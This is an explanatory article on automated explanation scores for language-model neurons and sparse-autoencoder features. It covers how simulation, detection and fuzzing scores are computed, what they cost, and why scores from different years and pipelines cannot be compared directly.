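# Automated explanation scores for neurons and features, and whether they can be compared across years

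## What an explanation score measures and what comparing years requires

An automated explanation score rates a description of a small part of a language model, such as a neuron or feature. One language model reads passages that activate the part and writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the part will be active in other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the part's actual activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model.

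Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had mostly relied on people inspecting neurons by hand, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. OpenAI saw it as an advantage that the new method would improve as language models did. But this also makes scores hard to compare across years. If the models that write and grade the descriptions improve each year, scores can rise even when the neurons, and people's understanding of them, haven't changed.

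### Neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and for every token it has an activation value, a number that is high for some inputs and close to zero for others. Bills and colleagues studied a part of GPT-2 XL that has 6,400 neurons in each of 48 layers, or 307,200 in all. The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the passages on which its activation is highest and see what they share.

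Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several kinds of context with no evident connection. A common hypothesis is that the model represents concepts a person would recognise, but each one is spread over a combination of neurons, so that any single neuron takes part in many concepts. A short description of such a neuron has to be vague or incomplete, so it will score badly no matter how good the model that wrote it is.

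Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo this mixing. An SAE is a small network whose encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of units, called features, only a few of which are non-zero on any one token. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations from those few. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which typically a few dozen are active at a time. Features tend to be more specific than neurons, though a feature can still activate on unexpected text.

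### One feature, from activations to a score

Language models fill three roles in the procedure. The subject model is the one whose internals are being explained, the explainer writes the descriptions, and the scorer grades them. One model can fill two roles, as GPT-4 did when it was both explainer and scorer for GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, as both explainer and scorer. One of their subject models was Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google.

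They began by running Gemma over 10 million tokens of web text and recording where each feature activated. In the 131,000-feature SAE, an average of about 15% of the features in each layer never activated in this sample, so those features have no passages to describe and a score cannot cover them.

For each remaining feature, the explainer received 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One example is a feature related to the word "buffer". When given the 40 passages with the highest activations, Llama described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, whether a physical barrier, a chemical or a region of computer memory.

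Paulo and colleagues then tested the descriptions on other passages. For each feature, they used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and 100 that did not. For the detection score, the scorer reads the description and judges whether each passage activates the feature. For the fuzzing score, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The buffer description had an accuracy of 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing.

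Paulo and colleagues also gave the explainer passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The resulting description covered "buff", "buffs" and the television show about Buffy, as well as buffers and cushions. It scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing. The feature seems to respond at least as much to a string of letters as to a concept, which was not clear from the strongest examples alone.

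The same feature, with the same subject model, explainer and scorer, scored 0.74 or 0.93 depending on which passages the explainer saw. Sampling passages from the whole range isn't always better. Another Gemma feature, which responds to descriptions of food and leftovers, scored 0.89 on both measures when the explainer saw the strongest passages. When the explainer saw passages from the whole range, it wrote an explanation about prepositions and articles, and the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.57, barely above guessing.

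### The score as a function

It helps to write down everything a published score depends on. Let M be the subject model, U the set of neurons or features under study, E the explainer, G the scorer, T the text, R the rule for sampling passages from it, and m the metric that compares predictions with true activations. For one unit u, the explainer produces a description d(u) from passages that rule R picks out of T. The scorer turns d(u) into predictions on further passages, and m compares them with a(u), the activations that u really has in M. The published number is an average over units:

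S(M, U, E, G, T, R, m) = average over u in U of m( a(u), G(d(u)) )

The notation is only bookkeeping, but it lists seven things that can change a score. Several of them include smaller settings. For instance, E covers the explainer's prompt as well as the model. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) kept GPT-3.5 as the explainer and changed only how the prompt laid out the passages. The average score on randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the same change made almost no difference.

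R includes chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one setting at a time for SAE features of two models. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, redrawing the passages at random with all other settings fixed accounted for 59% of the variance in one type of score, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. They tested one layer of each model and make no claim beyond that, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing two SAEs on a single draw.

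Two scores can be compared on one argument of the function only if the other arguments are the same, or if someone has measured how the differences affect the score. Paulo and colleagues varied only U, running features and neurons of the same Gemma model through the same explainer and scorer. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the 131,000-feature SAE and 0.62 for neurons, even after they made the neurons sparser by keeping only the 32 most active on each token. U therefore accounts for the 0.14 gap, at least for this pipeline.

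Knowing the effect of a difference is harder, because it requires running both versions on the same items. The research group EleutherAI did a little of this in 2024 with scorers of different sizes. The scorers gave different but correlated scores to the same descriptions, and the group suggested that one could estimate a calibration curve from one scorer to another.

### Two numbers with the same name

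Most published comparisons across years fall far short of this condition. The simulation score, for example, is the correlation between true activations and those a scorer predicts for every token, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average of 0.15 for the original GPT-2 XL study, and Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.29 for features of Gemma 2 9B. From these figures alone, scores appear to have nearly doubled in two years.

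| Argument | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Gemma 2 9B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | 1.5 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Units | 307,200 neurons | 100 SAE features |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
| Scorer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
| Text | Excerpts from GPT-2's training data | RedPajama-v2, a web-text collection |
| Sampling of test passages | Strongest excerpts mixed with random ones | Every tenth of the activation range, plus silent passages |
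| Metric | Correlation, averaged by mean | Correlation, summarised by median |

The two columns have only the use of correlation in common, and the other changes don't all affect the score in the same direction. Moving from neurons to features should raise it, going by the fuzzing result above. Moving to a larger subject model should lower it, if GPT-2's relatives are any guide. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the original study as finding that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. The difference of 0.14 is the net result of these and several other effects, which partly cancel, and we can't separate them using the two published numbers.

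Adding a later result to the chart would make progress look greater but the comparison less meaningful, because the result comes from the smallest of the three models. Van der Ben and colleagues found mean simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for features of Pythia-160M, depending on which of four text collections they used. These scores are well above the earlier 0.15 and 0.29, but Pythia-160M has roughly a tenth of GPT-2 XL's parameters.

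The scorer sometimes changes for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Lee and colleagues wanted to follow the original method, but OpenAI's API did not return the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. They used a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer instead and got 0.12 for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer. The drop from 0.15 in the original study, published five months earlier, does not mean that GPT-2 XL became harder to explain. It does not isolate the effect of the scorer either, because Lee and colleagues scored 480 neurons and the original study scored all of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same change of scorer for the same reason.

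### What a rising score could be evidence for

If scores rise from one year to the next, people might conclude that the units have become easier to describe, that explainers have become better at describing them, or that people understand language models better. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whether units have become easier to describe depends on M and U, so testing it requires running the old and new units through the same pipeline, as in the comparison of Gemma's neurons with its features. The result can also reflect the choice of units more than the model, since Gemma did not become simpler when researchers started describing it through an SAE.

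Testing whether explainers have improved requires changing the explainer while keeping the units and the scorer fixed. When Paulo and colleagues did this, descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.70, those by Llama 3.1 70B 0.76, and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a human 0.75 each. Better explainers raised the score in this experiment, but only up to a point.

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts activations, and no choice of settings will make it measure understanding. In an example OpenAI gave with its first release, a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The description "activates on full stops" could score very well without settling which. The framework in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checks whether a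 neuron activates on all and only the text its description covers, and also whether the neuron plays the causal role the description implies. By these tests, even the most confident of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Score inflation and the null baseline

Score inflation is a rise in the score that comes from the measuring pipeline, not from what the score is meant to measure. Paulo and colleagues used different scorer models on the same descriptions of the same Gemma features. The median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That 0.07 rise is half of the apparent gain between the GPT-2 XL and Gemma figures.

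Whether a rise in scores counts as inflation depends on the claim. A rise caused by a better explainer is inflation if the claim is that units have become easier to describe, but it is the result if the claim is about how good explainers are. A rise caused by a better scorer is harder to count as a real gain, because none of the three claims is about the scorer.

A score also has to be compared with its null baseline, which is the score a pipeline reaches when there is nothing to explain or when the description carries no information, for example because it belongs to a different feature. With random descriptions, Paulo and colleagues got medians of 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation. They also tested an untrained SAE with random weights, whose features correspond to nothing in particular, and it still reached 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing. Measured from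 a baseline of 0.51, a fuzzing score of 0.76 is only about halfway to a perfect 1.

A random-description baseline shows when a pipeline gives points to uninformative explanations. It helps much less when the scorer has improved, because a random description gives even an excellent scorer no useful information. The baseline for simulation should therefore stay close to zero whichever scorer is used, and subtracting it would leave nearly all of that extra 0.07 in place.

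## Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues published simulation scoring in May 2023 and applied it to GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 uses only a neuron's description to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

### Writing the description

The method starts from text on which the neuron is strongly active. According to Lee and colleagues, the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they put the five excerpts with the highest single activations in a prompt for GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and a pool of the 20 strongest.

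The prompt lists each excerpt one token per line, with the token's activation beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. This layout takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard for a person to read. GPT-4 then completes a sentence about what the neuron looks for. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one such explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

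### Predicting the activations

GPT-4 now becomes the simulator. Its new prompt contains the description and an excerpt that the explainer did not see, but none of that excerpt's activations. For each token the simulator has to predict a whole number from 0 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Bills and colleagues could read off the probabilities of "0" to "10" and take a weighted average:

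s = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

If GPT-4 assigns 80% probability to "0" and 20% to "10", the simulated activation is the weighted average, 2. This average reflects the simulator's uncertainty, which a single answer would discard.

The token-by-token version of the method makes one request for each token, so a 64-token excerpt needs 64 requests. Each prompt ends at the token whose activation the simulator must predict. The all-at-once version makes a single request, with a prompt that contains the whole excerpt and the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The simulator's probabilities at those positions give its predicted activations. This works only if a number is a plausible continuation after a run of "unknown", so the examples at the top of the prompt start with "unknown" and switch to real numbers partway through. Because the two versions use different prompts, they may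 give different predictions even with the same model.

Both versions require token probabilities, and Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as the simulator because it did not provide them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce could not use most proprietary models for the same reason. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they wanted to describe every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B. Even the all-at-once version was too slow for that, because the prompt is long and only a large model can do the task from a prompt alone, so they trained a small model to output the activations directly.

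### The correlation, worked by hand

Let a be the true activation on a token and s the simulated one, and let ā and s̄ be their averages over all the test tokens. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)² )

The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test excerpts. Computing a correlation for each excerpt and averaging them can give a different score, and the difference matters.

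For example, the text "cost £5 or €6" can be split into six tokens. If a unit responds to currency signs but the explainer has described it as "the pound sign", the simulator predicts a strong activation on "£" and a small chance of activation on the "5" after it. The actual and simulated activations both average 2 across the six tokens.

| Token | True a | Simulated s | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
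|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| £ | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| or | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| € | 7 | 0 | 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products of the deviations add up to 26. The squared deviations add up to 50 for the true activations and 80 for the simulated ones, so r = 26 / √(50 × 80) = 0.41. If the description had been "currency signs" and the simulator had predicted 9 for both signs, r would be 72 / √(50 × 108) = 0.98. The predictions of 9 are too high for both tokens, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores overall scale. The score is slightly below 1 because the simulator predicts equal activations where the true ones are 5 and 7.

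The example simplifies a case from a 2023 LessWrong post, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. GPT-4 explained a feature in a small model as the dollar sign in financial data, and the explanation scored 0.38. In one of the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, its activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign.

### Top-and-random excerpts

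A neuron is strongly active on so few tokens that a modest random sample of test excerpts may contain hardly any of them. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones, which researchers call top-and-random scoring. Choi and colleagues explain that the random excerpts lower the score of a description that is too broad, because it predicts activity where there is none. Atkinson and Feucht add that using top excerpts to test a polysemantic neuron near its maximum shows how well the method would work if polysemanticity were solved.

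Scores on random text were generally low, and top-and-random scores were higher. Part of the gap comes from mixing the two kinds of excerpt. Suppose a top excerpt has three tokens with true activations 2, 10 and 6, and a random excerpt has three tokens at 0. A simulator that predicts 9, 9, 9 for the first and 0, 0, 0 for the second doesn't distinguish among the three active tokens, yet the pooled correlation is 0.79. On the top excerpt alone, its predictions don't vary, so the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero).

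This affected the LessWrong post's comparison of learned features with the raw coordinates of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. The features scored no better than the raw coordinates on top-and-random excerpts, but they scored higher on both top excerpts and random excerpts when the post scored the two separately. For example, some coordinates stayed high throughout excerpts full of numbers. Descriptions such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" distinguished those excerpts from random ones but predicted none of the variation inside an excerpt.

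Top-and-random scoring can also give a high score to an over-broad description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score despite being wrong about "2001".

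Recall is the share of a unit's activity that the description covers, and precision is the share of inputs matching the description that activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that testing only on strongly activating inputs is equivalent to measuring recall alone. Adding five random excerpts tests precision only slightly.

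The name "top-and-random" doesn't specify the mix of excerpts, either. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, while the LessWrong post used five of each. The post also ranked excerpts by their average activation, whereas Bills and Choi ranked them by their highest activation on a single token, and it kept only those random excerpts in which the feature's activation varied. Two top-and-random scores from different years may be computed on random text with very little overlap.

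### What the GPT-2 XL neurons scored

Scores vary widely around the average of about 0.15 over all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. At that level, judging by GPT-4's simulation, a description accounts for most of what the neuron does in its strongest excerpts. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

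Selecting neurons by their score also favors those that scored high partly by chance. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 and rescored them with the original prompt and GPT-4 as the explainer. The average was 0.23. Some of the drop is due to the simulator, since they had to use GPT-3.5, and some is regression to the mean.

One experiment suggests that low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues looked for directions, weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, that would be easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and adjusted the weights to bring its activations closer to the simulated ones. Then they repeated the cycle with a new explanation. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons.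 The gap is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure optimises the same score used to judge the directions. But the experiment does show that the same explainer and simulator could produce high scores, and that scores depend heavily on the unit being explained.

Is the correlation a sensible thing to measure? Bills and colleagues had a more direct test, ablation scoring, which they treated as the gold standard. They ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from the original. Call this disturbance D(sim), and let D(mean) be the disturbance when the neuron's average activation stands in for every value. Then

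ablation score = 1 − D(sim) / D(mean)

An ablation score of 1 means that the model behaves as if nothing had changed, and 0 means that the simulation is no better than a constant. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run on everything, so the study relied mostly on correlation scoring, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

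Later work gives the score some further support. Lee and colleagues tried five prompt layouts with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, and five of the researchers rated the descriptions without knowing which layout had produced each one. The layouts ranked in the same order by simulation score and by human rating, except that the third and fourth swapped places. The score can also separate good from bad descriptions of a single neuron. Choi and colleagues generated five candidate descriptions for a Llama neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". The one that named the fragments scored 0.86, and the others scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

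On the neurons that Choi and colleagues also described by hand, their automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated average is 0.46 higher than GPT-2 XL's 0.15 from a year and a half earlier, but this difference is not a clean measure of progress. Choi and colleagues' simulator was trained for the task, the test set had four top excerpts for every random one, and each description was the best of 25 candidates, chosen by simulation score on separate text. Nobody ran the GPT-2 XL neurons through this pipeline, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the neurons or the explainer.

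### Auditing the highest scores

To check whether a high simulation score means that a description is accurate, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons with scores above 0.8, 18% of all such neurons. They tested each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the text the description covers and on no other text.

To find text that the description covers, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it and a sentence containing each. If the neuron doesn't activate on these, the description is too broad. To find text that the description misses, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

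Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neuron didn't activate on about a third of the words that fit its description, and about half of its activity was on words that didn't fit. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. As a null baseline, Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with randomly chosen neurons and got an F1 of 0.00.

They also tried groups of neurons. For each description, they took the N neurons whose descriptions were closest to it in meaning and fitted a probe (a weighted sum of activations with a threshold) to predict whether a text fits the description. The baseline used N random neurons.

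| Neurons used | GPT-4 descriptions (F1) | Random pairings (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A fitted combination of 16 random neurons does almost as well as 16 neurons chosen by their descriptions, presumably because information about most concepts is spread widely across a layer.

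One inaccurate description was "days of the week". The neuron activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a class every Wednesday evening. But the days that failed to activate it were ones that did not follow the word "on", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was just as active on "drastic" and "major". Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with errors of this kind and found at least six in which the neuron also responded to the opposite of what the description named.

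A simulation score above 0.8 shows that a description is related to the neuron, since random pairings score zero. It doesn't show that the description is right in the ordinary sense. Within the sample, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1, so neurons near 0.95 were on average no better described than those near 0.82. I would not read too much into that number, because all 300 neurons come from a narrow band at the top, which can hide a correlation. Without neurons that scored 0.2 or 0.4, the audit can't show how well the score sorts descriptions over its whole range.

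The two measures also count activity differently. Huang and colleagues treat any activation above zero as active, while correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations. If a neuron is very active on years and faintly active on many other words, the explanation "years" would do badly on recall and still deserve a good simulation score. Whether that's a fault depends on whether the faint activations affect the model's behavior, which can't be determined from either measure.

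In the second half of the audit, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the published descriptions. In each layer, they swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those that had the highest explanation scores for the concept, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

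On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions worked no better than swapping random neurons, with number-related descriptions the one exception. A much simpler method, which ranked neurons by how active they were on words that fit the concept compared with other words, identified the causally important neurons far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

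This is a serious result for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit a model, but the descriptions may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. If no single neuron carries a concept, even a perfect description of a neuron would fail the test. The researchers concluded that neurons may be the wrong unit and that plain English may be too vague for these descriptions. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

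### From neurons to sparse features

The method needs one number per token, so it can score an SAE feature in place of a neuron with no other changes. The LessWrong post did this in the summer of 2023, a few months after the original release, with GPT-4 as the explainer, GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and Pythia-70M, a very small open model, as the subject model. In the first layer's MLP, the SAE features scored higher than both neurons and random directions, on samples of 40 to 150 units of each kind.

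But an SAE feature is exactly zero on nearly every token, and this changes what the correlation rewards. As the pool fills up with silent tokens that the simulator correctly predicts as silent, both averages shrink towards zero, and the formula approaches

r ≈ Σ a s / √( Σ a² × Σ s² )

A token now counts only if the feature is active there or the simulator predicts that it is. If activations and predictions are simply on or off, the numerator is the number of tokens where both are on, and the expression reduces to

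r ≈ √( precision × recall )

The precision in the formula is measured within the test sample, where top-and-random sampling makes it far higher than in ordinary text. The balance between precision and recall is therefore less fair than it looks.

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that one in ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text follows one of these words, and that the two are equally common. On a very large random sample, the description "the word 'stop'", which is too broad (recall 1, precision 0.1), would score about 0.32. The description "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow (precision 1, recall 0.5), would score about 0.71. Sampling five top excerpts and five random ones instead reverses the order. The top excerpts contain "stop" only where the feature is active, and the random ones probably don't contain the word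 at all, so the broad description scores 1 and the narrow one still scores about 0.71.

Random excerpts test explanations of neurons more thoroughly than explanations of sparse features. A GPT-2 neuron activates at least slightly on almost every token, so the simulator has to predict variation even in random text. For a sparse feature, a random excerpt tests only whether the description is so broad that it predicts activity in arbitrary text. As features become sparser and more specific, random excerpts less often catch descriptions that are slightly too broad. An SAE with more features can therefore score higher partly because the test is easier.

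Dropping the top excerpts doesn't solve the problem. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing even one activation, and without any the correlation is undefined. The LessWrong post avoided this by keeping only random excerpts in which the feature was active at some point. The post notes that this creates a different distortion, because such excerpts tend to share a theme with the top ones, which makes the two halves harder to tell apart and lowers the top-and-random score. A sparser feature can therefore score lower because it is cleaner.

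A large random sample would avoid these distortions, but the simulator would have to predict an activation for every token in the sample, for each SAE feature. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, would need tens of millions of explanations, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that the larger Llama models could need hundreds of millions or billions.

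## Detection and fuzzing scores

A test needs less compute if the scorer gives one yes or no per passage instead of a number for every token. EleutherAI published two such tests, detection and fuzzing, in July 2024. Paulo and colleagues then developed them further and added three more scores. Saving compute this way relies on an argument about what a description of an SAE feature has to get right.

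### A description as a yes-or-no classifier

An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the variation in its activations is between zero and non-zero values. A crude predictor could capture that variation by outputting zero where the feature should be inactive and the feature's average non-zero activation everywhere else. By this argument, a good description separates text that activates the feature from text that does not.

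How much the crude predictor captures depends on how similar the non-zero activations are to one another. If they have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the feature is active on a tiny fraction of tokens, the predictor's share of the variance is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The share is 80% when σ is half of μ, but only 50% when σ equals μ. The argument is therefore strong for features that activate at a fairly constant level and weaker for features whose activation level varies widely. It doesn't suit ordinary neurons, which are rarely inactive.

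Treating a description as a classifier also shifts attention to text that doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical feature, yet simulation scoring has concentrated on them. They think it matters more whether a description rules out the rest of the text.

### Detection

The scorer's prompt for detection contains the description and five shuffled passages with nothing marked. The scorer returns a list of five digits, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means it predicts that the passage activates the feature. A few solved examples come first to show the format. One has a description about positions in American football, and its passages include a sentence about a Patriots player (1) and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* (0).

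In detection, a passage counts as activating if the feature is active on any token in it. The scorer doesn't have to identify that token, so detection is less strict than simulation. A description that names the right kind of text but the wrong word in it can still score well.

Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt also instructs the scorer to return 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", although the passages carry no labels. The wording looks like a leftover from fuzzing. Judging by the scores, the scorer seems to do the task anyway, but correcting the sentence would change the test.

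### Fuzzing

Fuzzing marks tokens in a passage with double angle brackets, and the passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits the description. For the football description, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct, but one with "about" and "men" marked is incorrect, even though it mentions offensive line coaches.

In fuzzing, correctly marked passages have marks on the tokens where the feature is active. The difficulty of the test depends on how the pipeline makes the incorrectly marked passages, and this method has changed. In EleutherAI's first version, every passage activated the feature. The pipeline took seven passages from each tenth of the activation range, marked five correctly, and in the other two marked random tokens where the feature was inactive. The scorer therefore had to notice when the marks were on the wrong words in the right kind of text. EleutherAI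 reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples" and suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, describes a different procedure for the fuzzing score it credits to EleutherAI. It uses 100 activating passages with correct marks and 100 non-activating passages with random tokens marked in the same proportion. A scorer can often reject a non-activating passage by its subject, without looking at the marks. Paulo and colleagues' discussion of individual features suggests that they used this kind of negative passage too. The newer test is probably easier, so fuzzing scores from July 2024 and 2025 may differ for this reason alone.

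### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Detection and fuzzing both produce a list of yes-or-no answers, and researchers turn the list into a score in more than one way. Suppose that a test has P activating passages, of which the scorer correctly accepts TP, and N non-activating ones, of which it correctly rejects TN. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (P + N)

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / P + TN / N)

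When P and N are equal, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests with 100 of each, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. When they are unequal, a scorer can raise its plain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages. A scorer that always answers yes would have an accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chance is 0.5 on balanced accuracy whatever the mix, which is why EleutherAI used it.

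Some scoring methods assign each passage a number, such as a similarity or a probability. Converting these numbers to yes-or-no answers requires a threshold, and the result depends on the threshold chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Chance is again 0.5, and perfect separation is 1.

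Suppose the scorer gives three activating passages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two non-activating passages 0.5 and 0.2. The activating passage has the higher number in five of the six pairs of one activating and one non-activating passage, so the AUROC is 0.83. The balanced accuracy is also 0.83 with a threshold of 0.55, but it falls to 0.58 with a threshold of 0.4. A detection score given as an AUROC is therefore not on the same scale as one given as an accuracy, even if both come from the same scorer.

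None of these scores measures how often a description would be right in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of activating passages and rejects 90% of the rest, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.85. If the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 ordinary passages the scorer would accept 80 that activate it and 9,990 that do not. Fewer than 1% of the accepted passages would activate the feature. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of passage equal weight however rare one of them is, which is somewhat at odds with the argument that text that doesn't activate the feature matters most.

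### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

Paulo and colleagues' other three scores don't put a question to the scorer at all.

Surprisal scoring uses a base model, a language model without training to follow instructions. It measures how much more probable a passage x becomes when the description precedes it:

v(x) = log p(x | description) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good description should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages, and the score is the AUROC of this increase, v. In embedding scoring, a model with 400 million parameters turns the description and every passage into vectors. The score is the AUROC of the similarity between the description's vector and each passage's vector. A model with seven billion parameters gave similar scores.

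Intervention scoring measures a feature's effect on the subject model's output. Some features activate on text with no simple pattern but clearly affect the words the model produces next. When Paulo and colleagues boosted one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the model produced words associated with reputation, though the feature's detection score was only 0.6. To score such effects, they had the subject model write up to eight tokens after a prompt, once normally and once with the feature boosted. The score is how much more probable the feature's description is to a scorer given the boosted text than given the normal text.

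Intervention scoring kept the strength of the boost constant across features, because a strong enough boost makes the model repeat the same output, which is trivial to describe. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so the features with the lowest fuzzing scores are often not the ones whose effects are hardest to describe. The descriptions also differ, because for intervention scoring the explainer sees only the changes in next-token probabilities. The intervention score is a difference of log probabilities, so it has no fixed maximum and can't go on the same chart as the others.

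### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each. Bills and colleagues introduced two versions of simulation, "all at once" and "token by token."

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B (US dollars) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
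| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

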